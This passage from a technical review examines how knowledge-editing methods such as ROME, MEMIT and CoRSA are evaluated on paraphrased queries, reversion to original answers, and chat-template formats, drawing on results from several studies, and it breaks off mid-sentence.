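These CounterFact paraphrase scores are low. ROME scores between 0.42 and 0.47 on the three models that Yang and colleagues edited, whereas Meng and colleagues reported 96% and 99% for older models under the two-answer comparison. The models differ, but the different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap.

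Some of CounterFact's larger drop could come from its false facts, which may be harder to install firmly, but there is a sign that the prompts matter too. Realistic evaluation, in which the model writes freely and a judge scores the text, nearly always gives lower scores than token accuracy. On CounterFact paraphrases, however, it gives higher scores for five of the 17 editor-model pairs (ROME on Llama-3-8b, for example, rises from 0.422 to 0.491). It never does so on the paraphrases of zsRE or QAEdit, or on any set's edit prompts.

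A likely explanation is that the model sometimes writes a few other words before the new answer. Token accuracy gives no credit for "speaker of English", while a judge can accept it. The realistic setting also adds an instruction to the prompt, which could account for some of the difference. Nobody has counted how many CounterFact paraphrases invite extra words before the answer. I expect the share to vary widely between relations, since "is headquartered in" clearly calls for a place.

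### The unedited model as a ceiling

A tester can separate bad prompts from bad edits by running the unedited model on the same paraphrases, with the same decoding, and counting how often it gives the original answer. If the unedited model doesn't write "French" after "Danielle Darrieux, a native", the edited model's failure to write "English" there is weak evidence against the edit. Suppose the unedited model gives the original answer on 80 of 100 paraphrases and the edited model gives the new one on 60. The edit then accounts for about 20 points of the 40-point shortfall, and the prompts account for the rest.

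An even better method is to score the edited model only on those 80 prompts, which applies the per-query filter for known facts to the paraphrase set.

Under the two-answer comparison, CounterFact's paraphrases look almost as clear as its edit prompts. Meng and colleagues' figures imply that unedited GPT-2 XL ranks the true answer higher on 77.8% of edit prompts and 75.3% of paraphrases, and GPT-J on 83.7% and 81.4%. But this comparison hides the problem, because a model can give "French" a higher probability than "English" even when its most likely next word is "of". The ceiling for an edited model's score has to be measured with the same scoring rule as the score itself.

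ROME scores 96.4% on GPT-2 XL, well above the 75.3% ceiling, so the ceiling isn't a strict limit. It estimates the score we'd see if the new fact replaced the old one at the same strength. Editing methods often install the new answer more strongly than that. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer's first token an average probability of 27.0% on a sample of 1,000 facts it knew. After a ROME edit, the new answer's probability on paraphrases is higher than the true answer's by an average of 62.7 percentage points.

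This extra confidence is strong enough to make edits detectable. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, a simple classifier used only the model's 1,000 highest next-token probabilities on a paraphrase. It distinguished successful ROME edits in GPT-J from unedited facts with precision and recall of about 89% on CounterFact. An edited model can therefore produce the new answer even when the prompt is too vague for it to recall an ordinary fact, and a score above the ceiling may be a sign of overfitting.

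The baseline score is also above zero, because unedited GPT-2 XL already prefers the false answer on a quarter of the paraphrases, and an editor that did nothing would pass those.

### Averages and facts that pass every prompt

Even with good prompts and a strict rule, the usual average can hide how many facts fail somewhere. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if fact $i$ gets the new answer on paraphrase $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ facts and $K$ paraphrases each, the mean over prompts and the share of facts that pass every prompt are

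$$M = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{ij}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{K}s_{ij}.$$

Editing papers normally report $M$. Someone who relies on a particular edit will care more about $A$, because users won't all choose the same wording. If each of ten rewordings succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all ten succeed for only about 35% of facts ($0.9^{10}$).

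Independence is probably too pessimistic. The rewordings all query the same edit, so a fact that passes one is more likely to pass the next, and this correlation raises $A$. The same mean of 90% can come from very different patterns of failure:

| Pattern of failures over ten paraphrases | Mean over prompts | Facts that pass all ten |
|---|---|---|
| One fact in ten fails every prompt | 90% | 90% |
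| Half the facts never fail; the rest pass each prompt with probability 0.8 | 90% | 55% |
| Every prompt passes independently with probability 0.9 | 90% | 35% |
| One template fails for every fact | 90% | 0% |

A published mean does put limits on the missing figure. Each fact that fails must fail at least one prompt, so the share of failing facts is at most $K(1-M)$, which gives

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1-K(1-M)\bigr) \;\le\; A \;\le\; M.$$

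CounterFact tests each edited fact with two paraphrases. ROME's mean score of 96.4% on GPT-2 XL therefore means that at least 92.8% of facts passed both, while MEND's 65.4% means that between 30.8% and 65.4% did. Averaging over two prompts hides little for a strong editor, but two prompts are a small test. If each fact were tested with ten independent prompts, each with ROME's 96.4% success rate, only 69% of facts would pass all ten.

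The last row of the table shows that, under the stricter measure, one bad template can bring the share to zero even if every edit is sound. Before computing $A$, a tester should therefore remove the prompts that the unedited model fails. This leaves some facts with fewer prompts than others, and a fact with three prompts passes them all more easily than a fact with ten, so the comparison is fair only between facts with the same number of prompts left.

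## Testing with wider rewording, and how often the original answer returns

A paraphrase set is more informative if each rewording changes one feature of the query, because a failure then points to the feature that the edit depends on. For the Darrieux edit, whose edit prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", a tester could use these:

| Change | Reworded query |
|---|---|
| Synonym for the relation | The native language of Danielle Darrieux is |
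| Different syntax | Danielle Darrieux is a native speaker of |
| Alias or short form of the name | The mother tongue of Darrieux is |
| Description in place of the name | The mother tongue of the actress who played the title role in *The Earrings of Madame de…* is |
| Subject placed late | Of all the world's languages, the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is |

For ROME, the synonym and late-subject rewordings change only the words before the name. The new-syntax rewording also changes the words after it, and the description removes the name.

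Combined changes are worth testing after the single ones. In *UniEdit*, a benchmark built from Wikidata, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that most editors score lower when a rephrased query also uses aliases for the subject and object than when it is only rephrased.

### Checking that the meaning stays the same

A rewording is fair if the new answer follows from the edit alone. To check this, a tester can replace Darrieux with an invented name, tell a reader that "the mother tongue of Mara Lindqvist is English", and ask the reader to complete the reworded query. The invented name prevents the reader from relying on knowledge of Darrieux.

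"Mara Lindqvist is a native speaker of" is clearly an acceptable paraphrase. "Mara Lindqvist spoke the language" is doubtful, since someone who grew up with English may also have spoken French. CounterFact uses the second wording in one of its two Darrieux paraphrases. If the edited model completes it with "French", the edit may have failed, but the answer doesn't contradict the edit.

Another CounterFact record changes the country associated with the Mandailing language from Indonesia to Poland. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives its test prompt as "The Mandailing language originates from". This prompt is also slightly unfair, because people can speak a language in a country where it didn't originate.

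The checks that benchmark builders describe may not catch such shifts. Chen and colleagues had a language model write their queries, ran automated checks that each one contained the subject and pointed to the right object, and then had people evaluate them. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, read 200 random queries from their benchmark, RippleEdits, and judged every one sound, meaning that its subject, relation and object have compatible types. This standard excludes "The capital of Hilary Clinton is" but would allow a change from "mother tongue" to "spoke the language".

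A reversed question such as "Who is a native speaker of English?" asks for different information, so it isn't a rewording. It has hundreds of millions of correct answers, and even a perfectly edited model need not name Darrieux. It also can't show reversion, because it asks for a person and the original answer is a language. Reversal makes more sense for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital. Even then, it tests whether the edit works from object to subject, and ROME's edits don't work in that direction. Chen and colleagues therefore keep reversal separate from rephrasing and from subject aliases.

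### Aliases and descriptions

Replacing the name with an alias seems to do little harm, but replacing it with a description does a lot. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of an edit that changes the sibling of the musician Prince. The alias query refers to him as Prince Roger Nelson. The description query refers to him as the founder of Paisley Park Records, so answering it also requires knowing who founded the label.

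Cohen and colleagues ran the alias and description tests with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, counting a success if an accepted name for the new answer appeared in the first 20 generated tokens. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. On descriptions, GPT-2 XL averaged 37.7% with ROME, 39.1% with MEMIT and 13.6% with MEND.

The study measured the alias figure under favourable conditions. It counted only edits that had worked on the direct query, and only test queries that the unedited model could answer. This isolates the effect of the edit but leaves out any alias the model didn't know. In the subset with well-known subjects, each edit had an average of 4.7 alias queries, more wordings per fact than the standard sets offer. However, these queries change only the name and keep the same template.

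A likely reason for the contrast is that a model familiar with both of Prince's names has built similar hidden states for them by the edited layer. The model may need more layers to identify a person from a description, and by then it has passed the layer that holds the edit.

Further evidence that these edits depend on the subject's name comes from Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*. They applied ROME and MEMIT either at the last token of the subject, as usual, or at the last token of the whole question:

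| Editor and position of the edit | Original question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, end of subject | 77.9% | 68.4% |
| ROME, end of question | 44.1% | 23.6% |
| MEMIT, end of subject | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| MEMIT, end of question | 37.6% | 27.1% |

ROME's paraphrase score is 88% of its score on the original question when the edit is at the name, but 54% when the edit is at the end of the question.

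Harder query sets can erase the benefit of an edit. Chen and colleagues' generality test mixes rephrasing with aliases, reversals and questions that need several steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE scored 99.9% on the edit prompts but 51.9% on this test, where the unedited model scored 51.8%. ROME scored 51.4%, though it also scored only 75.8% on the edit prompts. The test covers much more than paraphrase, so these scores don't measure paraphrase alone, but GRACE scored almost the same as the unedited model, which suggests that its stored entries hardly ever matched these queries.

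### Paraphrase success under realistic evaluation

Yang and colleagues scored paraphrases as well as edit prompts with free generation and a judge model. Here are the results for Llama-3-8b, with the average over all 17 pairs of editor and model in the last row:

| Editor | CounterFact, edit prompt | CounterFact, paraphrase | zsRE, edit prompt | zsRE, paraphrase | QAEdit, edit prompt | QAEdit, paraphrase |
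|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.916 | 0.613 | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.560 | 0.576 |
| ROME | 0.877 | 0.491 | 0.820 | 0.789 | 0.691 | 0.570 |
| MEMIT | 0.882 | 0.557 | 0.803 | 0.781 | 0.649 | 0.566 |
| GRACE | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.103 |
| WISE | 0.212 | 0.075 | 0.091 | 0.075 | 0.121 | 0.138 |
| All 17 pairs | 0.557 | 0.283 | 0.438 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.351 |

ROME's score drops 39 points from edit prompt to paraphrase on CounterFact, but only three on zsRE. The gap between the two datasets is even wider under teacher-forced token accuracy, where ROME's paraphrase scores are 0.422 on CounterFact and 0.971 on zsRE, so the scoring rule can't fully explain it.

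The prompts are an obvious possible cause. zsRE's paraphrase is a lightly reworded question, while CounterFact's is an unfinished statement, sometimes a vague one with an unrelated sentence in front. The instruction "Please answer the question" also suits a question better than a fragment. The instruction can't be the whole cause, though, since CounterFact's edit prompts are fragments too and ROME scores 0.877 on them.

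Yang and colleagues describe the zsRE edits as counterfactual too, so conflict with the model's existing knowledge may not explain why the results on CounterFact are worse. (The Panzer 58 record, with its true answer, is evidently not typical of their version of zsRE.) GRACE's score of 0.032 also suggests that an unedited Llama-3-8b almost never gives zsRE's new answers, so prior knowledge doesn't account for ROME's 0.789. The model may still hold zsRE's original answers less firmly, since some of its questions are about obscure subjects. Rerunning CounterFact's paraphrases without the unrelated sentences, on facts that the model is known to hold, would help to show whether those sentences or the model's prior knowledge explains the difference.

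In the QAEdit columns, GRACE oddly does better on paraphrases than on edit prompts, and the same happens on the other two models. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly in their original wording, but did not apply this filter to the paraphrases. The unedited model probably answers some of the paraphrased questions correctly, and these count as successes for GRACE. An editor that did nothing could therefore pass nearly a tenth of QAEdit's paraphrases.

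Larger and newer models also show big drops. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, edited all the facts in a dataset into Qwen3-32B at once. Their FictBio dataset contains realistic updates, such as a new chief executive, whose new answers are invented people. MQuAKE-CF contains false facts.

| Editor | FictBio, original query | FictBio, rephrased | MQuAKE-CF, original query | MQuAKE-CF, rephrased |
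|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3% | 37.7% | 78.0% | 52.5% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 61.7% | 93.2% | 65.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5% | 63.2% | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrased questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ROME's score drops further on the realistic updates than on the false ones, which is more evidence that false facts alone don't explain the drop. The perfect scores in the last row come from training on several wordings of each question, so they show that varied training examples help with similar test questions, but they are weaker evidence that such training helps with other kinds of wording.

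An instruction to reason step by step before answering did far more damage, cutting ROME's score on the original FictBio queries from 90.3% to 5.3%. Gao and colleagues don't report how much of this drop was due to reversion, but they print one clear reversion from MQuAKE-CF. The model first stated the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, then called it "fictional" and went back to the pre-edit version.

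### Counting original answers directly

Nguyen and colleagues counted how often updated models gave the original answers. They compared four ways of updating a model: LoRA, MEMIT, F-Learning (which trains the model to forget the old answers before it learns the new ones) and their own method, CoRSA. Their main experiment, which they call a "single update", updates every fact in the dataset in one batch (2,191 facts for CounterFact and 1,000 for zsRE).

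All four methods scored at least 97% on the edit prompts of both datasets with Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. The paraphrases gave these results, in per cent:

| Editor | CounterFact, new answer | CounterFact, original answer | CounterFact, neither | zsRE, new answer | zsRE, original answer | zsRE, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 25.29 | 9.81 | 64.90 | 68.95 | 6.80 | 24.25 |
| MEMIT | 26.95 | 8.58 | 64.47 | 69.10 | 8.32 | 22.58 |
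| F-Learning | 28.71 | 7.07 | 64.22 | 70.00 | 5.57 | 24.43 |
| CoRSA | 39.71 | 1.28 | 59.01 | 72.10 | 2.21 | 25.69 |

The "neither" columns are 100 minus the sum of the other two. If some outputs contained both answers and were counted twice, the true "neither" figures would be a little higher.

On CounterFact, most outputs contain neither the original answer nor the new one. One printed example from the same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct closely resembles the Darrieux edit, changing Bernard Giraudeau's native language from French to Polish. When prompted for his native language, the LoRA model output "Dutch" and the MEMIT model output "Hebrew". The F-Learning and CoRSA models both output "Polish".

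Another example puts an unrelated sentence before the prompt: "Manaudou is a French surname. Edina High School is located in". The edit had changed the school's location from Minnesota to Pennsylvania. The four models answered Ireland, Rome, Michigan and England, so none gave the edited answer or reverted to the original one.

MEMIT's success rate is 42 points lower on CounterFact than on zsRE, yet its reversion rates are almost the same, at 8.58% and 8.32%. LoRA's reversion rates differ by three points. If the model reverted because CounterFact's edits are false, it should give the original answer much more often there. Instead, we see answers that are neither the original nor the edited one, which fits better with difficult prompts or a poorly anchored edit. These results come from a different model and from batch editing, so they don't show whether the same is true of Yang and colleagues'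 ROME results.

CoRSA has the lowest reversion rate on both datasets. On MQuAKE, the third dataset, its rate is 0.03%, compared with 3.57% for LoRA, 5.50% for MEMIT and 1.20% for F-Learning. On zsRE, CoRSA gives the original answer 4.6 points less often than LoRA but the new answer only 3.2 points more often, so its rate of other failures is slightly higher.

### How CoRSA lowers the rate

CoRSA trains a LoRA adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only the new answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that as they trained Qwen on MQuAKE, the new answer became likely, but the original stayed likely too.

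So CoRSA adds a second loss, taken from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a model to prefer one answer over another. Let $m(\phi)$ be the log-likelihood margin with the adapter, and $m(0)$ the margin in the unedited model. The total loss for one fact is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log p_\phi(a^* \mid x) \;-\; \log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,m(\phi) - m(0)\,]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1. The first term raises the new answer's probability. The second falls as the margin widens, so training also pushes the original answer down.

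The other main part of the method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The gradients of the two loss terms can conflict, so CoRSA also removes the conflicting part of each before combining them.

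Nguyen and colleagues justify this with a bound on the damage that later training can do. Suppose an edit leaves a margin $\gamma$, and later training changes the adapter by $\Delta$. The margin then shrinks by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\|\Delta\|^2 - g^{T}\Delta,$$

where $g$ is the margin's gradient at $\phi$ and $\kappa$ limits how sharply the margin curves nearby. The new answer stays more probable than the original as long as this amount is smaller than $\gamma$. A wide margin and a small $\kappa$ both help.

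The bound covers changes to the weights with the prompt held fixed, so it doesn't cover paraphrases, which change the prompt. For paraphrases, the argument rests on the general finding that flatter solutions generalize better, and on an ablation. On CounterFact with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CoRSA's paraphrase success falls from 66.3% to 52.8% without SAM and to 61.1% without DPO. The ablation doesn't report how often the original answer returns, so it can't identify which part prevents reversions. DPO is more likely, because it is the only part that explicitly penalizes the original answer.

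### Reversion after later updates

An edit that holds at first can still come undone when someone edits other facts. Nguyen and colleagues took the models they had updated with CounterFact and trained them further on MQuAKE. They then measured how often the original CounterFact answers came back:

| Model | CoRSA | F-Learning | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 7.72% | 10.53% | 12.68% | 17.09% |
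| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.71% | 8.29% | 6.38% | 11.48% |

CoRSA again has the lowest rate, but its 7.72% on Qwen is six times its rate before the second round of training. The comparison is rough because the second measure covers facts that had seemed overwritten and may use a different denominator.

The printed examples, which use footballers' teams, show why each output needs a label. One edit changed Gary Cahill's team from Chelsea to Crystal Palace. After a batch of updates about other players, the LoRA model answered Chelsea again, which is a reversion. The MEMIT model answered Arsenal and the F-Learning model answered Nottingham Forest, neither of which was his original team. For Danny Welbeck, all three models gave the original answer, Manchester United.

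### From failure rates to reversion rates

Yang and colleagues made one edit at a time and used a judge model, while Nguyen and colleagues edited thousands of facts together. The closest match between the two studies is MEMIT on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It fails on 44% of CounterFact paraphrases in the first study and 53% in the second. On zsRE, the failure rates are 22% and 29%. These results agree fairly well, given the differences in model version, batch size and scoring.

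Neither study reports how often those Llama failures gave the original answer, but the table above includes this for Qwen. With MEMIT, Qwen failed on 73% of CounterFact paraphrases and gave the original answer in 12% of those failures. On zsRE, it failed on 31% of paraphrases and gave the original answer in 27% of those failures.

Cohen and colleagues sorted failures by hand and found similar shares. They took 200 failed queries for each model edited with ROME and labelled them as the original answer, an abstention (such as "unknown") or noise:

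| Model edited with ROME | Original answer | Abstention | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

These samples cover every type of query in RippleEdits, including ones that need several steps of reasoning, so they aren't a direct measure for paraphrases.

In Yang and colleagues' study, ROME failed on 51% of CounterFact paraphrases. If 12% to 27% of those failures were reversions, the reversion rate would be about 6% to 14%. This is a rough estimate, because the 12% to 27% range comes from other models and partly from another editor. That range would be far too low for GRACE, where nearly every failure should be a reversion.

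Nguyen and colleagues' rates could also be too low, because they don't report excluding facts that the unedited model didn't know. If the unedited Qwen gave the listed original answer on only half of the CounterFact paraphrases, LoRA's 9.81% reversion rate could be as high as 19.6% among the cases where reversion was possible.

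## Asking a direct question, with and without a chat template

CounterFact's edits use unfinished statements as prompts, but people usually ask a chatbot questions. Someone who edits a model with "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" will probably want to know whether the edit also holds for "What is the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux?" Both prompts call for the same fact, but the model has to do more to answer the question.

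In the statement, the name comes before "is" and the answer, but the question has a question mark right after the name instead. The words before the name also differ, so the question can interfere with a ROME edit through both the key and the value.

The answer to a question also starts a new sentence. A language is the natural next word after a prompt ending in "is", but a model answering a question could start with "English", or start with "Danielle" or "She" and name the language several words later. Models trained to follow instructions often delay the answer this way, as LLaMA3 did on zsRE's questions.

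The opening words of the edited model's answer could help or hurt the edit. If the answer starts with "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the model has reproduced the edit prompt, and the edited weights act on the name a second time. If it starts with "Danielle Darrieux was a French actress", the word "French" probably makes the original answer more likely.

Let $o$ be whatever the model writes before it names a language, which may be nothing. The probability that the first language it gives as the answer is the new one, $a^*$, is

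$$P(a^* \mid x) = \sum_o p(o \mid x)\,P(a^* \mid x, o).$$

Suppose an edited model answers with a bare language name 10% of the time, and 95% of those answers are "English". The other 90% of the time it writes a full sentence, and 60% of those sentences give "English". Comparing the probabilities of "English" and "French" as the first token measures only the bare answers, where "English" is much more likely, so the edit counts as a success even though the model fails to give the new answer 36.5% of the time.

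### The question as raw text and inside a template

A chat template is the fixed wrapping that an instruction-tuned model expects around each message. It consists of special tokens, which stand for no ordinary text, and role names such as "user" and "assistant". This table lists, in order, what a Llama-3 model reads in each version of the Darrieux query:

| Part of the input | Cloze prompt as raw text | Question as raw text | Question in the Llama-3 template |
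|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start-of-text marker | Start-of-text marker | Start-of-text marker |
| User header | – | – | Marker that opens a header; "user"; marker that closes it; blank line |
| Before the name | The / mother / tongue / of | What / is / the / mother / tongue / of | What / is / the / mother / tongue / of |
| Name | Danielle Darrieux | Danielle Darrieux | Danielle Darrieux |
| After the name | is | ? | ? |
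| End of the user's turn | – | – | End-of-turn marker |
| Assistant header | – | – | Marker that opens a header; "assistant"; marker that closes it; blank line |
| Plausible next word | English | English, or almost anything | English, Danielle or The |

Each ordinary word here is roughly one token, while the name probably takes several. In the cloze prompt, one token separates "Darrieux" from the answer. In the template, six do: the question mark, the end-of-turn marker, the three tokens of the assistant header and the blank line. The model makes its first prediction at the blank line, so the attention layers have to carry the edited information there from "Darrieux".

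In a chat template, the user header comes before the name and can change the key. The prefixes that ROME and MEMIT use to prepare for such changes are ordinary words, not role markers. It is hard to predict how much of the edit's shift (the fraction $\alpha$ in ROME's equation) remains when the header is present.

The role markers also change how the model behaves. Instruction tuning trained it to reply after the assistant header and to finish with an end-of-turn marker. When a question arrives as raw text, without these markers, the model might add another question or keep writing after it has answered. The template should therefore reduce the trailing errors that lowered ROME's score in Yang and colleagues' tests, though it also encourages the full-sentence replies in which an edit can fail.

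A system prompt is a turn before the user's that holds a developer's standing instructions, such as "Answer briefly". It also precedes the name, so it can change the key. An instruction to answer in one word would make the question more like a cloze prompt, and an instruction to explain the answer would make it less like one. Some software adds a default system prompt when the tester writes none, so it is safest to record the full input that reaches the model.

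### Comparing statements and questions on the same edits

Direct comparisons are rare. The clearest is in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, where Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested whether zsRE suits base models, which have had no instruction tuning. They edited facts as questions, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" After each successful edit, they gave the model the matching unfinished statement, such as "The architect of Villa Kampen is". The model failed to produce the correct answer about 70% of the time.

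Gupta and colleagues conclude that facts edited this way don't become part of the text generation process, and they use CounterFact for the rest of the paper. Their result is strong evidence that success in one format may not carry over to another. It would be more informative if they also reported how often the unedited models succeed on such statements and how many of the failures gave the original answer.

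The result also doesn't show how often an edit made on a statement fails when the model is asked a question. A base model that learns to output a name straight after a question mark has learned something quite narrow. An edit made on a statement might transfer better, because an instruction-tuned model often restates the question before it answers.

CounterFact uses statements and zsRE uses questions, so comparing results on the two datasets appears to offer an indirect test of question format. In the CoRE paper, Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset and scored both sets under their strict string rule. All five editors with results on both datasets scored much lower on zsRE's edit prompts than on CounterFact's. For example, MEMIT scored 90.9% on CounterFact and 48.7% on zsRE, and CoRE scored 92.4% and 50.0%.

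But the facts differ as well as the format, and the gap depends heavily on the rest of the setup. Yang and colleagues made one edit at a time, scored the answers with a judge model, and found a gap of only eight points for MEMIT on a similar Llama model. More importantly, in both studies the editors computed their zsRE edits from the questions themselves, so the scores don't measure how well an edit computed from a statement would work when the model is asked a question.

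### Four combinations of editing and testing

An editor can compute an edit from raw text or from a templated prompt, and a tester can then query the model in either format. That gives four cases:

| | Tested on raw text | Tested inside the template |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited on raw text** | Gupta and colleagues; the main results of Park and colleagues | The chat test of Park and colleagues, which uses no question |
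| **Edited inside the template** | No clear results from these studies | Probably the fine-tuning reassessment's results "with template" |

For a chatbot, the top-right case is the main concern, because a developer may compute an edit with a standard benchmark script and then deploy the model behind a template. Yang and colleagues' task instruction is a milder mismatch of the same kind, but it still made most of GRACE's edits fail.

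### The fine-tuning reassessment

In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) make the most widely applicable claim about templates. They study unstructured editing, where the new knowledge is a passage of text that the model should reproduce when queried. They score the output with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

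They edited Llama3-8B-Instruct with 975 passages based on CounterFact. Their main results average ROUGE-L over the original query, a paraphrase of it, and unrelated queries whose answers shouldn't change. With the template, the average rose from 43.22% to 71.34% for fine-tuning, and from 56.34% to 70.60% for AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that adapts how many trainable parameters each part of the network gets.

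The 43.22% is probably a copying error. All eight numbers in the fine-tuning row "without template" match, to two decimal places, AlphaEdit's scores in the paper's main results, which are for a different model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and dataset. Until Xiong and colleagues correct the row, the 28-point gain for fine-tuning shouldn't count as evidence.

AdaLoRA's row has no such match, and its separate scores are more useful than the average:

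| Query | AdaLoRA without template | AdaLoRA with template |
|---|---|---|
| Original query | 95.07% | 100.00% |
| Paraphrased query | 33.14% | 75.18% |
| Unrelated queries, similarity to the output before the edit | 40.80% | 36.62% |
| Average | 56.34% | 70.60% |

Nearly all the gain comes from the paraphrases. One possible reason is that the template puts the same six or so tokens before every answer, however the query is worded, so training can partly associate the passage with those tokens. This would also explain why the template slightly lowers the score on unrelated queries, since the same tokens come before their answers too. The paper doesn't test this.

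It is also unclear which of the four cases the paper compares. Xiong and colleagues write that applying the template "during editing" improves performance, so the "without" condition certainly lacked it at editing. They don't state whether the test queries had it. There are three ways to read the comparison:

| Reading | "Without template" | "With template" |
|---|---|---|
| Template changes at both stages | Edited raw, tested raw | Edited in template, tested in template |
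| Tests always use the template | Edited raw, tested in template | Edited in template, tested in template |
| Tests never use the template | Edited raw, tested raw | Edited in template, tested raw |

The last reading is unlikely, because a mismatched edit would then have to beat a matched one by 42 points on paraphrases. AdaLoRA's 95.07% on the original query slightly favours the first reading, since we might expect a mismatch at test time to lower the score more. Under the first reading, the result would be a reason to use the template throughout, but it wouldn't measure the effect of editing without a template and then testing with one.

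ROUGE-L over a passage is also a poor measure of reversion. If a model reproduces a 100-word passage exactly but puts back the one original name, it still scores about 99%. A low score doesn't identify reversions either, since a model can get one by stating the right fact in different words.

### CoRE's chat test

Park and colleagues tested raw edits inside a template more directly, though their aim was to study distracting context. They put a sentence before a cloze prompt such as "Tim Cook is employed by". In the raw condition, the sentence and the prompt form one piece of text. In the chat condition, the sentence is the user's whole message, and the assistant's turn already starts with the prompt, which the model continues.

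In this test, the user makes a remark instead of asking a question (the printed example is about a new iPhone case), and the assistant's reply opens with an unrelated statement written by the tester. The appendix explains that this keeps the prompt aligned with the way the model generates text. It also prevents the model from choosing how to open its answer, so the test covers the role markers but not most of the other difficulties of a question.

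The table below shows success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent. The first pair of columns uses random sentences, not chosen for any link to the fact, so it better shows the template's own effect. Each figure in that pair is the average of three from the appendix. The other sentences contain a word closely linked to the original answer. PMET, JEEP and EMMET are successors of MEMIT.

| Editor | Random sentence, raw | Random sentence, chat | Linked sentence, raw | Linked sentence, chat |
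|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 93.5 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| CoRE | 96.2 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 84.9 |
| PMET | 73.2 | 67.1 | 66.0 | 54.2 |
| JEEP | 65.2 | 65.2 | 62.6 | 56.7 |
| EMMET | 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 91.1 |

With a random sentence, moving to the chat format lowers scores by between zero and six points. With a linked sentence, it lowers MEMIT's score by almost 13. Park and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models give extra weight to user input, which would make a distracting sentence more distracting in the user's turn. The larger drops therefore seem to come mostly from combining the template with context, and the template alone probably does limited damage on a prefilled cloze prompt.

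EMMET's steadiness may result from damage to the model. In the main experiments, the edited model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.9% to 15.1%. A model this badly damaged may output the new answer almost regardless of the surrounding text.

These scores come from the shorter, 10-token window. After linked sentences in raw text, MEMIT scored 86.5% in this test but 72.7% in the main experiments, which used 50 tokens. The shorter window probably explains most of that difference, because it ends before many outputs return to the original answer. Full replies in the chat format would presumably have lower scores than those in the table.

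### Running the missing comparison

A tester could fill the gap by editing each fact into two fresh copies of the model, using the raw cloze prompt for one and the templated question for the other. The tester would then give both copies, and the unedited model as a baseline, the raw cloze prompt, the raw question and the templated question.

If only the raw edit fails on the templated question, the mismatch between editing and testing is the likely cause. If both edits fail there but pass on the raw question, something about the template is interfering. If the raw edit passes the cloze prompt and fails both questions, the template isn't needed to explain the failure. Prefilling the assistant's turn with the cloze prompt, as in the CoRE test, would also help. An edit that passes with this opening and fails without it depends on how the answer starts.

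### Facts that come back only with their passage

Editing from a passage creates a related problem called context reliance. The edited model can recite the whole passage but can't answer a question about one fact in it. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits two earlier papers from 2026 with describing the problem and measures it for five editors.

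The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UnFine, a benchmark that pairs each passage with separate questions about its facts. The passage columns give ROUGE-L for the query used in the edit. The single-fact columns give the hit rate, or how often the answer to a separate question contains the complete key phrase.

| Editor | UnFine-UnKE, passage | UnFine-UnKE, single facts | UnFine-CF, passage | UnFine-CF, single facts |
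|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100.0 | 43.8 | 100.0 | 71.2 |
| COIN, simplified | 100.0 | 36.7 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 34.8 | 100.0 | 62.1 |
| μKE | 97.5 | 19.6 | 98.1 | 42.3 |
| UnKE | 89.7 | 16.7 | 94.2 | 37.0 |

COIN is a fine-tuning method designed to reduce context reliance, while μKE and UnKE are locate-then-edit methods for passages. The two metrics differ, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give an exact loss, but three editors reproduce every passage almost perfectly and miss more than half of the single facts on UnFine-UnKE. On UnFine-CF, rewording the passage query also lowers FT-M's passage score, from 100.0 to 59.4 on Llama and to 28.4 on Qwen2.5.

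Wu and colleagues trace the problem to teacher forcing during the edit. For a query $x$ and a passage $c$ of $|c|$ tokens, editors usually minimise

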